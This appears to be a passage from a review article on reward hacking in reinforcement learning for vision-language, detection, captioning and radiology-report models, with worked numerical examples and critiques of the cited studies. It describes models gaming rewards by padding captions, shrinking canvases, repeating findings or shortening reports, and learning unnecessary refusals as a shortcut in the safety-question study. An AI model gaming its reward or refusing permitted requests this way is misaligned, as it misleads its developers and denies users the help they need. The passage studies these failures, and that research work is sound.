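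The forged region takes up about 4% to 6% of the image on average, so a model that boxed the whole image every time would have a mean IoU of about 0.05. On the test forgeries it identified correctly, the model's mean IoU was 0.32, and 27% of its boxes had an IoU above 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that reward hacking "does not dominate" in their setting, and the evidence supports this conclusion for whole-image boxes.

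The evidence is weaker for boxes that are merely too large. The median IoU was 0.25, which could come from a box that covers the whole forged region and is four times as big, or from a box of the right size that is off by 60% of its width. The paper doesn't report the box sizes needed to distinguish the two cases. The box reward made little difference to mean IoU, which was 0.30 after imitation, 0.31 after the full reward training, and 0.29 without the box reward.

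The exploit may have stayed rare because the model had already learned from 50,000 examples to draw boxes of a sensible size, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model samples. The reward also levels off at high coverage. With k = 10 and τ = 0.5, raising coverage from 0.8 to 1 raises the reward only from 0.95 to 0.99. But this gives limited protection, because the training algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within a group, as GRPO does. If every rollout in the group gets the verdict and format right, that small difference can still push the model towards bigger boxes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that oversized boxes remain possible in principle and suggest adding a penalty on area.

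### Training only on images that contain the object

A model can also get worse when the reward rule is sound. This happened to Falcon Perception-HD when its reward training included the token that marks whether the requested object is present. The model outputs this token, "object found" or "no object found", before any objects, and all the training images contained the requested object.

Chaybouti and colleagues measured the damage with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the model's yes-or-no decisions with the truth:

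$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The counts here refer to whole images, and TN is the number of images that the model correctly reports as not containing the object. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose 100 images contain a cyclist and 100 don't. A model that judges 80 of each correctly has an MCC of 0.60. If it instead reports a cyclist in 98 of the images that contain one and in 70 of those that don't, its MCC is 0.38. The measured change was about this large:

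| Training | MCC | F1 on images that contain the object |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.60 | 62.2 |
| Reward training | 0.39 | 66.0 |
| Reward training without updates to the presence token | 0.62 | 63.9 |

The model that had become worst at recognising when an object was absent had the highest F1. A model that reports "object found" more readily also outlines more of the objects that are present, and this version of F1 excludes the images where it reports objects that aren't there. Another version of F1 rose from 67.0 to 73.3, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have chosen the damaged model.

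Chaybouti and colleagues explain the damage in two ways. In the main text, they say that every rollout on these images contains "object found", so training reinforces the token whether the reward is high or low. But the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so their effects on a token that all the rollouts share should cancel out. In the appendix, they propose instead that rollouts with higher rewards also tend to be more confident that the object is present. That is hard to reconcile with the order of the output, because the model generates this token first, when it has only the image and the request, which are the same for every rollout.

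A simpler explanation would be that some rollouts began with "no object found", although the paper implies that none did. If an image contains six cyclists, such a rollout misses them all and scores −6, while one that finds four scores −2. Training would then make "no object found" less likely, which is correct for every training image but wrong for many others.

The repair is simple and doesn't depend on which explanation is right. A stop-gradient makes the program treat the presence token's probability as a constant when it calculates the update, so that token contributes nothing while all the later ones train as before. MCC then rose slightly above its original value on each of the benchmark's seven parts.

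This failure came from the training data, so it isn't reward hacking in the strict sense. "Object found" was the right answer for every training image, and the model never earned reward by doing its task badly. The reward subtracts 0.3 for each invented object. On a street without cyclists, a model that reports two would score −0.6 and a model that reports none would score 0, but the training set contained no such street. Shen and colleagues had the reverse problem, since their prompts included absent objects but their rule didn't count the answers about them. A heavier penalty on false boxes wouldn't have helped Falcon Perception-HD learn when an object is absent, and adding more decoys to Shen and colleagues' prompts wouldn't have closed the loophole in mAP.

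Chaybouti and colleagues could also have added images without the object. They decided against it because, they argue, such images only teach the model to decide whether the object is present, which they believe reinforcement learning can't improve. That seems too strong, because whenever some rollouts reported an object and others didn't, the correct ones would earn a higher reward.

### Captions with nonsense endings

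Captioning researchers ran into similar problems years before GRPO, when they began to train on CIDEr. The metric needs human-written captions but no preference labels, so it is the kind of fixed rule that supposedly prevents hacking. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016), CIDEr at first rewarded incomplete sentences too generously. The researchers solved this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so captions that broke off early lost credit for the missing marker.

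Other strange endings persisted. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) explains that CIDEr also penalises captions that are too short. A model can avoid the penalty by padding a short caption with common words, which carry little weight, as in "a little girl holding a cat in a of a." *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018) shows that captions with such endings had high CIDEr scores, and that deleting the endings reduced performance by around 6%. Part of that paper's solution was to sample several captions for each image and learn only from the one with the highest reward. The endings disappeared, and performance stayed about the same.

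Some researchers added a second metric, SPICE, which compares the facts in captions rather than their exact words. But SPICE accepts duplicate facts, so a model can apparently exploit it by repeating itself.

*CCCaption* (2026) relies even less on matching reference captions, which can be biased or incomplete. It scores a caption for completeness (how many of the facts in the image the caption covers) and correctness (how many of the caption's facts the image supports). Padding such as "in a of a" states no fact, so it should no longer raise the reward, but neither score seems to penalise it.

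### Sorting exploits by their cause

Most of these failures come from something the rule doesn't count: boxes for absent categories, the size of a box, or the grammar of a caption. A developer can often find such a gap before training by looking for a bad output that would score as well as a good one. *Visual-RFT*'s reward has this kind of gap, because a model can raise its score by reporting only the easiest pedestrian. The MedForge results show that a model may not exploit a gap, but a developer who finds one knows what to measure.

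Gaps in the training data are harder to notice. If the training images never show a situation, the reward can be correct on every image and keep rising while the model gets worse in that situation. The fault in Falcon Perception-HD appeared only on images that didn't contain the requested object, and neither reading the rule nor inspecting the model's outputs on the training images would have revealed it.

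The output format also determines which bad outputs are easy to produce. A VLM that writes boxes as text can add another box with a few more tokens. Shen and colleagues also assigned every box a confidence of 1, so the model couldn't mark a guess as doubtful. By contrast, the segmentation model SAM 3 can report at most 200 objects, which limits how many false detections it could produce in an image.

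*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) gives a clear example from outside perception. A model writes drawing code that should reproduce a picture, and the reward compares the rendered drawing with the original. The code also sets the canvas size, and the model learned to make the canvas extremely small, which removed most of the detail and made the reward artificially high. In a version that drew from text prompts, the model wrote the words of the prompt into the image.

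A convenient format leads to hacking only if the reward rule also fails to penalise the result, so a developer may be able to prevent the exploit by fixing either one. The drawing researchers kept the same image comparison but rendered every drawing at the size of the original picture, so the model could no longer choose the canvas size.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides exploits into decision hacking, evidence hacking and reward-form hacking. As their names suggest, these categories describe where an exploit appears more than what allowed it, so they can be combined with a classification by cause. For example, the paper reports that crude rewards for mentioning certain keywords as evidence can create new shortcuts, while checking whether the evidence matches the image in meaning helps reduce hacking. Classified by cause, the keyword shortcuts come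 from a gap in the rule, which counted words without checking them against the image.

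## Does a rising reward mean better perception?

A rising reward shows that the training algorithm is working, but it does not guarantee better perception. The reward can rise while the benchmark metric it approximates stays flat or falls. The metric can rise while the outputs get worse according to an oracle, a stronger and more expensive evaluator. And outputs that score well with the oracle may still be of little use to the people who rely on the model.

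### Does the benchmark metric follow the reward?

Pinto and colleagues had reason to check this, because their rewards score one image at a time while mAP and PQ score a whole collection. They plotted reward and metric on COCO's validation images during training and saw no significant divergence, either for detection or for panoptic segmentation. In detection, nearly all of the improvement came early:

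| Training steps | mAP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 20,000 | 52.3 |
| 40,000 | 52.7 |
| 60,000 | 53.2 |

The metric was still rising slightly at the last of these points, so the curves show neither overoptimisation nor where it would have begun.

This result doesn't hold for every reward. When Shen and colleagues used the mAP of single images as the reward, mAP on the test images fell. A developer can test for this gap without new annotations, since the reward and the metric use the same ones.

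The shared annotations also limit what the test can reveal. If the people who drew the boxes often left out distant cyclists, a model that ignored distant cyclists would score well on both the reward and the test. Pinto and colleagues write that where the metric differs from the intended use, developers may need to validate the model further or redesign the reward. They add that no reward is guaranteed to improve performance in the intended use.

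### Comparing the reward with an oracle

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, published in July 2026, compares rewards with the judgments of a much larger model. In its main task, a VLM receives an image and a question and must decide whether to answer or refuse. For example, it should answer a harmless question about a photograph of a kitchen but refuse to explain how to hurt someone with the knives shown.

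The team took its examples from public safety benchmarks and used no preference labels. Instead of human annotators, another model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled each training example as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference answer. The team then trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first by imitation and then with GRPO on 649 examples.

The simplest reward, called outcome-only, depends mainly on the label and on whether the response contains a phrase such as "I cannot":

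| Example | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

It also subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 if the response is longer than five words. A further penalty applies to repetitive text.

Under these rewards, refusing is the better choice whenever the model is unsure. If an example is risky with probability p and otherwise benign, the average reward is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering. Refusing therefore gets the higher reward when p is above 1/3. In the training set without ambiguous examples, 36% were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best by refusing everything.

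The reward also does not depend on an answer's content. A helpful 100-word answer to a benign question scores 0.6 (1.5 − 1.0 + 0.1), while an empty six-word remark scores 1.54.

The second reward, called answer-aware, weakens the incentive for both shortcuts. It halves the weight of the refusal score, scores answering an ambiguous question higher than refusing it, and adds 3√c, where c is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. A response with a quarter of those words gains 1.5 points, and one with all of them gains 3.

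The oracle was Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. It flagged responses as reward hacking if, for instance, they refused unnecessarily or gave a generic answer. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses flagged. In a separate comparison, the oracle scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10.

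On the 320 test examples without ambiguous cases, the reward hacking rates were:

| Model size | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models with the better reward. But the 32-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone gave a worse response than before training in 54.9% of cases, three times its hacking rate, and its average score fell by 0.64 points. The penalty per word may explain part of the difference between the two rates, since it could make acceptable answers shorter and less informative without turning them into refusals.

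With the answer-aware reward, the same model's average score rose by 0.22 points, although 26.4% of its responses got worse, counting even the smallest drops. If every change were one point, 26 worse responses and 48 better ones per 100 would produce the same average gain. The average can therefore rise even when many responses get worse, which matters if those responses concern one kind of image.

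When the team added ambiguous examples, the smallest model's hacking rate with the outcome-only reward rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. Only 182 of the 512 examples in the larger test set were ambiguous, so if the rate on the clear examples stayed the same, the rate on the ambiguous ones was about 58%. The researchers blame the reward more than the difficulty of the examples. Their explanation fits the scoring, which gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it.

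### Did training create the failures?

A model that gives bad answers after training may also have given them before. To distinguish these old failures from new ones, the researchers introduced the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among responses that earn a higher reward than the model's response before reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose the oracle labels 30 of 100 responses as hacking, and the reward rose on 50 of the questions. If 20 of the 30 hacking responses answer those questions, the reward hacking rate is 30%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 20/50, or 40%. Hacking is then more common among the responses that gained reward than among the rest.

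The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the ordinary hacking rate for the smallest and largest models under both rewards, though the difference was smaller with the answer-aware reward. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was acceptable. If a model first refused a harmless question in 40 words and later refused it in eight, the reward would rise because of the per-word penalty, and the case would count as a newly rewarded failure. The before-and-after scores are better evidence, and they show that most of the largest model's responses got worse under the outcome-only reward.

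The team also trained the smallest model to answer questions about charts, using a reward that checked only the format of the response. The reward rose by a factor of 4.7, but accuracy rose by a factor of only 1.1, and the oracle's average score fell.

The two factors are hard to compare, because accuracy that starts above about 21% can't rise by a factor of 4.7. The paper also reports the accuracy gained per unit of reward, which was 0.172 for the format-only reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer. This ratio depends on the scale of each reward, but it supports the same conclusion.

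### Why checking for keywords made things worse

The third reward tries to make the model look at the image. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B listed what it saw in each picture, about 19 short phrases on average. The reward then added a bonus for mentioning items on the list and a penalty for other words:

$$0.5 \times 1.5\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed items mentioned}}{\text{items on the list}}} \;-\; 0.8 \times 2\,u$$

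where u is the share of the response's content words that appear neither on the list nor in the reference answer.

If a user asks what a sign says in a street photograph with 16 listed items, a response that mentions only the sign gets a bonus of 0.19. Naming nine more listed items, such as a dog, a bench and a car, raises the bonus to about 0.59, although the user asked about none of them. The rule also gives "the dog is under the bench" and "the dog is on the bench" the same score. It penalizes correct details that are missing from the list. If such details make up a quarter of the content words, the response loses 0.4 points.

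The hacking rate was higher with this reward than with the answer-aware reward at every model size. It rose from 25.5% to 27.7% for the smallest model, by 3.4 and 2.7 points for the two middle sizes, and from 11.9% to 14.1% for the largest. Each difference is 7 to 11 responses out of 320, which could be chance for any one model. Chance is less likely to explain an increase at all four sizes, but the models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. The results are strong evidence that the keyword check didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

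For charts, the team replaced the word lists with a VLM that judged whether the image supported the response. Supported responses scored 1, partly supported ones 0.25, and unsupported ones -1. The team instructed the judge not to accept a stock refusal that merely lists objects. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. A decrease is plausible because a judge that evaluates the meaning of a claim is harder to satisfy by naming objects.

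The comparison changed both the task and the method of checking, although the paper says that only the method varied. The keyword check ran on safety questions and the VLM check on charts, where hacking was already less common. Testing both checks on both tasks would separate the effect of the check from the effect of the task.

The chart result has a further problem, because the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged responses during training and served as the oracle. According to the paper's evaluation appendix, the oracle never took part in training, but the paper's definition of this reward contradicts this. Some of the fall from 10.0% to 8.5% could therefore come from responses that suit this judge. The two roles used different instructions, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Evaluating with a different VLM, or having people check a few hundred responses, could show how much of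 the improvement is real.

This overlap doesn't affect the safety results, because none of the rewards in that part of the study used the oracle. It also doesn't affect the accuracy figures for the format-only reward.

### When can a proxy mislead?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) count a proxy as safe only if it never ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order to the true objective. Otherwise, the proxy is hackable. The street scene with ten pedestrians showed that the panoptic reward of Pinto and colleagues is hackable with respect to PQ, yet training on it still raised PQ. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

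One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all, the proxy never scores the worse of two plans higher, though it may score them equally.

That guarantee disappears if the robot acts partly at random. Suppose one plan always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic. The first is worth 1.5 rooms to the owner and the second 1, but the proxy scores them 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all random behaviours are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every behaviour the same score. A model that samples its outputs behaves randomly, so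 almost any practical reward for perception is hackable in principle.

The strict definition rules out nearly everything, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker one. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true objective on the behaviour of a base model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the model scoring lower on the true objective than the base model did. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which also covers a model that exploits a flaw in the reward without getting worse.

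One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally. But the self-driving cars trained to maximise it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps couldn't move.

### A worked example

A detector can show the same pattern. Take a photograph with ten pedestrians. The proxy is the number of pedestrians found, and the true objective is that number minus the number of false alarms. Before reinforcement learning, 1,000 sampled outputs look like this:

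| Outputs | Found (proxy) | False alarms | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 333 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 333 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The correlation between the proxy and the true objective is 0.89. A developer who checked 100 outputs would have a 90% chance of missing the bad one.

Now the developer trains on the proxy with a KL penalty of weight β. The best the model can do is to multiply each output's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β allows it to move further from its starting point:

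| Training | Outputs with 20 false alarms | Average proxy | Average true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 6.00 | 4.65 |
| β = 1 | 1.9% | 7.75 | 5.54 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.9% | 8.25 | 3.77 |
| β = 0.2 | 98.5% | 9.97 | −9.76 |

The proxy rises from row to row, while the true objective first improves, then falls below its starting value, and finally collapses. With β = 0.5, the correlation among the model's own outputs is already −0.93. The reward has not changed, but training has made a once-rare output common enough to affect the correlation.

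Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of damage. If r is the correlation before training, Δ the change in the average, and σ the standard deviation before training, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² measures how much training changed the model. It is the average factor by which training changed the probability of each of the trained model's outputs, minus 1. In the example with β = 1, χ² is 1.57, and the formula guarantees that the true objective rises by at least 0.74. It actually rises by 0.88. With β = 0.5, χ² is 20.4, and the formula allows a fall of up to 1.02. The actual fall is 0.89.

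The result suggests penalising χ² instead of the KL divergence. When an output becomes 100 times more likely, its contribution to the KL divergence is proportional to the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, while its contribution to χ² is proportional to 100. The χ² penalty therefore acts much more strongly on outputs that were once very rare.

In the team's experiment with a language model, the median true reward was 16.4 before training and 9.2 after training with no penalty. It was 16.8 with a KL penalty and 16.9 with a χ² penalty, so using a penalty mattered much more than which one was used. The two penalty results use the best weight for each method, and a developer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble finding that weight.

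### How far can training go?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human preference labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels to use as proxies. They treated the large model's score, called the gold reward, as the true objective.

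For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β isn't the penalty weight from the example above. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. It is back to zero, the level before training, when the divergence reaches about 55. Larger proxy models and more preference labels gave better gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

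Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. For example, if the true reward has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, the expected true reward rises by three quarters of any gain in the proxy. Gao and colleagues conclude that something other than such noise must cause the fall. For vision models, this suggests that small random errors in the position of annotated boxes are less dangerous than a consistent gap in the reward, such as never penalizing a certain kind of false box.

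In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the gold reward the model reached at a given distance from its starting point. The researchers caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

Later work found the same shape elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

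$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true rewards. If every response is relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data thus raises the ceiling by less than 40%, and moving the model further than the data can support brings no benefit. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, a curve of this form explained at least 97% of the variation.

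All these curves come from language models with rewards learned from preferences. A fixed rule such as IoU doesn't use preference data, so a shortage of it can't cause flaws in the rule and more of it can't fix them. The detection curves from Pinto and colleagues may be only the rising part of a similar curve, or their reward may have no flaw serious enough to cause a fall.

How far a model has moved during training also matters when comparing algorithms. In a stress test, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and far less for anything else. The hacking rate was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other rollouts as its baseline. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But in the smallest model, GRPO raised the reward more slowly than the other two algorithms tested,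 so it may have hacked less because it had learned less. Gao and colleagues found that two methods that looked very different at the same KL divergence looked more alike at the same proxy reward. Comparing GRPO and RLOO at equal reward would show whether GRPO is more robust.

### Does the oracle match real use?

In most of these experiments, a model, or oracle, stands in for the true objective, and it has flaws too. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their language model on the reward they treated as true because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. An oracle is most trustworthy when nobody trains on its scores. Even then, a developer who tries many rewards and keeps the one the oracle scores highest is slowly optimising against it.

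The answer-aware reward in the July 2026 study counts words from a reference answer, and the oracle used to evaluate that reward is given the same answer. If the reference is too cautious or misreads the image, both may give high scores to responses with the same flaw. This could make the answer-aware reward look better than it is. The oracle also belongs to the same model family as the models it judges, and may make some of the same mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the hacking rates they report may reflect the oracle's biases.

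Its main task is also only loosely related to perception. The oracle's instructions define hacking largely as unnecessary refusal, stock phrases and unhelpful caution. A model could see every object in a photograph correctly and still fail by refusing to discuss it. The rates of 42.6% and 11.9% are therefore weak evidence of how often a detector would draw false boxes or a depth model would misjudge a distance.

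Experts may disagree with an automatic grader of medical reports, and a car may not drive more safely when its detection score improves. To measure either problem, developers need evidence from the setting where people use the model. This evidence is easier to get for some tasks than others. In the robot-grasping task that Pinto and colleagues propose, for example, the gripper either holds the object or drops it, so a developer can count the drops without using another model to grade the result.

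## Can an automatic grader stand in for a radiologist?

A radiologist writes a short report on each chest X-ray, with a findings section that describes what the image shows and an impression section that explains what it means for the patient. VLMs can draft such reports, and developers have started to tune these models with reinforcement learning. The objective is a report that a doctor could safely act on, but the usual proxy is an automatic grader that compares the draft with a radiologist's report on the same image.

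Reference reports are plentiful because hospitals produce them anyway. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a hospital in Boston, covers about 228,000 imaging studies. Preference labels are scarce because each one takes a radiologist's time and has no use in treating the patient. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the cost of collecting them at scale prohibitive, and tunes one model on about 148,000 MIMIC-CXR examples. If a radiologist needed two minutes to compare two drafts, one comparison per example would take nearly three working years. By contrast, *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences from two radiologists on just 100 pairs of reports.

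### How the graders score a report

The oldest graders measure word overlap. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the draft's word sequences also occur in the reference. It can give a low score to "no evidence of collapsed lung" when the reference has "no pneumothorax seen", although they mean the same thing. BERTScore compares the words' embeddings instead, so it can recognise the similarity. But it can reward plausible statements that are wrong, as *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns.

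CheXbert is a language model that labels a report for 14 observations, including pneumothorax (air around a partly or fully collapsed lung), fracture and pneumonia. A program runs it on both reports and calculates F1 from the two sets of labels. The labels don't record a finding's side or size, and they can be less reliable on reports from elsewhere. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports that CheXbert's performance varied on the paper's dataset, and introduces a replacement labeller.

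RadGraph extracts more detail by turning each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities, such as body parts or abnormalities, and whose edges are the relations between them. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes RadGraph F1 as the average of the F1 scores for entities and relations. Suppose the reference report has six entities and three relations. If a draft has four entities, all correct, and two relations, one of them correct, its entity F1 is 0.8 and its relation F1 is 0.4, so its RadGraph F1 is 0.6.

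GREEN uses a language model to count errors. Ostmeier and colleagues trained the model to imitate GPT-4's assessments of 100,000 pairs of reports. It lists the findings on which the two reports match and sorts the errors into six types: false findings, missing findings, wrong location, wrong severity, and comparisons with earlier scans that the draft invents or omits. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is

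$$GREEN = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

or zero if no finding matches. The grading prompt, which *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces, ends its criteria with an instruction to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. Taken literally, this would exclude the first two types of error.

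This example shows how much the graders can disagree. Suppose the reference is "There is a small left pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion. The heart size is normal." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) The table compares three drafts. It assumes that CheXbert and GREEN read them correctly and that CheXbert F1 counts only findings marked as present. The word-pair score, a simplified BLEU, is the share of the draft's adjacent word pairs that occur in the reference.

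| Draft | Word pairs | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small pneumothorax on the left. No effusion. Normal heart size." | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reference with "no left pneumothorax" | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Reference with "small right pneumothorax" | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Word overlap ranks the only correct draft last. CheXbert F1 gives a perfect score to the draft with the pneumothorax on the wrong side, which could lead a doctor to treat the healthy lung. GREEN detects both mistakes but scores them the same.

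### Do the graders agree with radiologists?

According to *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a 2023 study by Feiyang Yu and colleagues found that BLEU and an F1 score based on CheXpert, CheXbert's predecessor, did not align with radiologists' judgements, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable. The team also built RadCliQ, a weighted combination of existing metrics, which agreed with radiologists better than any of the four. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* names RadGraph F1 as the strongest individual metric in this comparison.

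A related dataset, ReXVal, contains 200 draft reports for 50 X-rays, and six radiologists counted the errors in them. Ostmeier and colleagues used it to compare the metrics by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of reports and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a share (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs in the same order.

| Metric | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
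|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | about 68% |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | about 75% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | about 79% |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | about 81% |
| GREEN | 0.63 | about 82% |

It is unclear how close GREEN comes to a radiologist. The paper's table gives 0.81 for agreement among the radiologists, but its text gives a range of 0.48 to 0.64. The radiologists' counts of significant errors in the same report differed by 0.83 on average, and GREEN's count differed from theirs by 1.02.

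Agreement was weaker on preferences. When the two radiologists in the other test preferred the same report, GREEN scored that report higher in 62% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 75%, which includes 50%, or chance. Using GPT-4's error counts in the GREEN formula raised agreement to 68%, while asking GPT-4 directly which report was better gave only 23%. GPT-4 did better when it counted errors than when it gave an overall verdict, just as the judge in *RLAIF-V* did better with single claims.

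ReXVal has become a standard test, and Ostmeier and colleagues warn that new metrics may overfit to it. Later benchmarks test other abilities. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) points out that a single score can penalize a dangerous error and a harmless one equally. It uses ReEvalMed, which has 200 samples that test whether a metric detects significant errors and 200 that test whether it tolerates harmless variations. A grader that flagged every difference would get all of the first 200 right but fail on the rest.

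*RadMatch*, published in September 2026, extends such tests to CT scans of the body. A language model wrote three versions of each of 100 reports, inserting up to seven errors per version, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists from a group of four independently compared each version with the original. They recorded 1,582 errors, including some unplanned ones, but rated only 29% of them significant. They also disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed. This is a problem for graders such as GREEN, whose scores depend on which errors are significant, because there is no single correct count to match when radiologists disagree.

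### Tuning a model on a grader's preferences

Hein and colleagues used these graders to replace radiologists' preferences. They had CheXagent, a VLM for chest X-rays with 8 billion parameters, write four reports for each image, and used GREEN or BERTScore to score each report against the radiologist's reference. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring reports, unless all four tied, and trained the model on these preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or one of four related methods. This requires no human preference labels, but it still needs reports written by radiologists, which serve as annotations.

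The average of four versions of CheXbert F1, which had not been used to choose the pairs, rose from 47.9 to as much as 51.7 with GREEN and 54.6 with BERTScore. Surprisingly, BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, did better than GREEN, which was designed for radiology. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model may have overoptimised GREEN. For CheXagent-2, a stronger model, the average rose only from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN and fell slightly, to 55.0, with BERTScore.

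A radiologist also marked the errors in 18 reports on three X-rays. In these examples, training with GREEN seemed to produce better reports than training with BERTScore, although CheXagent's CheXbert results had favored BERTScore. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and the researchers call for larger studies with radiologists.

Training on GREEN also made reports longer. With DPO and the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, CheXagent's average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2, while the radiologists' reference reports averaged 58.4. Most of the added text was repetition, which GREEN's formula may explain. A report with three matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.60. If it repeats the three findings and the grader counts them twice, the score rises to 0.75.

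To discourage this, the team divided GREEN by the report's length relative to the reference, whenever the report was longer:

$$LC\text{-}GREEN = \frac{GREEN}{\max(\text{words in draft}/\text{words in reference},\ 1)}$$

A report that scores 0.75 but is twice as long as the reference now gets 0.375. Choosing the DPO settings by this score reduced the average length to 68.7 words. The team lacked the computing resources to rebuild the preference pairs, so the corrected score affected only the choice of settings. In the original pairs, the preferred reports were still about 7% longer than the rejected ones.

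Longer reports aren't always a sign of reward hacking. CheXagent-2's reports averaged only 46.8 words before training on GREEN and 60.9 after, which brought them closer to the length of the reference reports. The length correction also penalises a useful detail that the radiologist left out as much as it penalises a repeated sentence.

### Reward mixtures for report writing

Newer systems mostly use GRPO, which samples new reports throughout training and so gives the model more chances to exploit a grader. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards on RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter chest X-ray model. Training on RadCliQ, BERTScore or a word-overlap metric improved all the measures. Training on RadGraph F1 raised only that score and led to very short reports, which the researchers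 describe as strong signs of reward hacking.

Rewarding a model for entity F1 doesn't stop it from leaving out much of a report. If a reference contains 20 entities, a draft with 8 entities, 7 of them correct, has an F1 of 0.5. So does a draft with 20 entities, 10 of them correct. A model that is more accurate when it includes fewer entities can therefore shorten its reports without losing reward.

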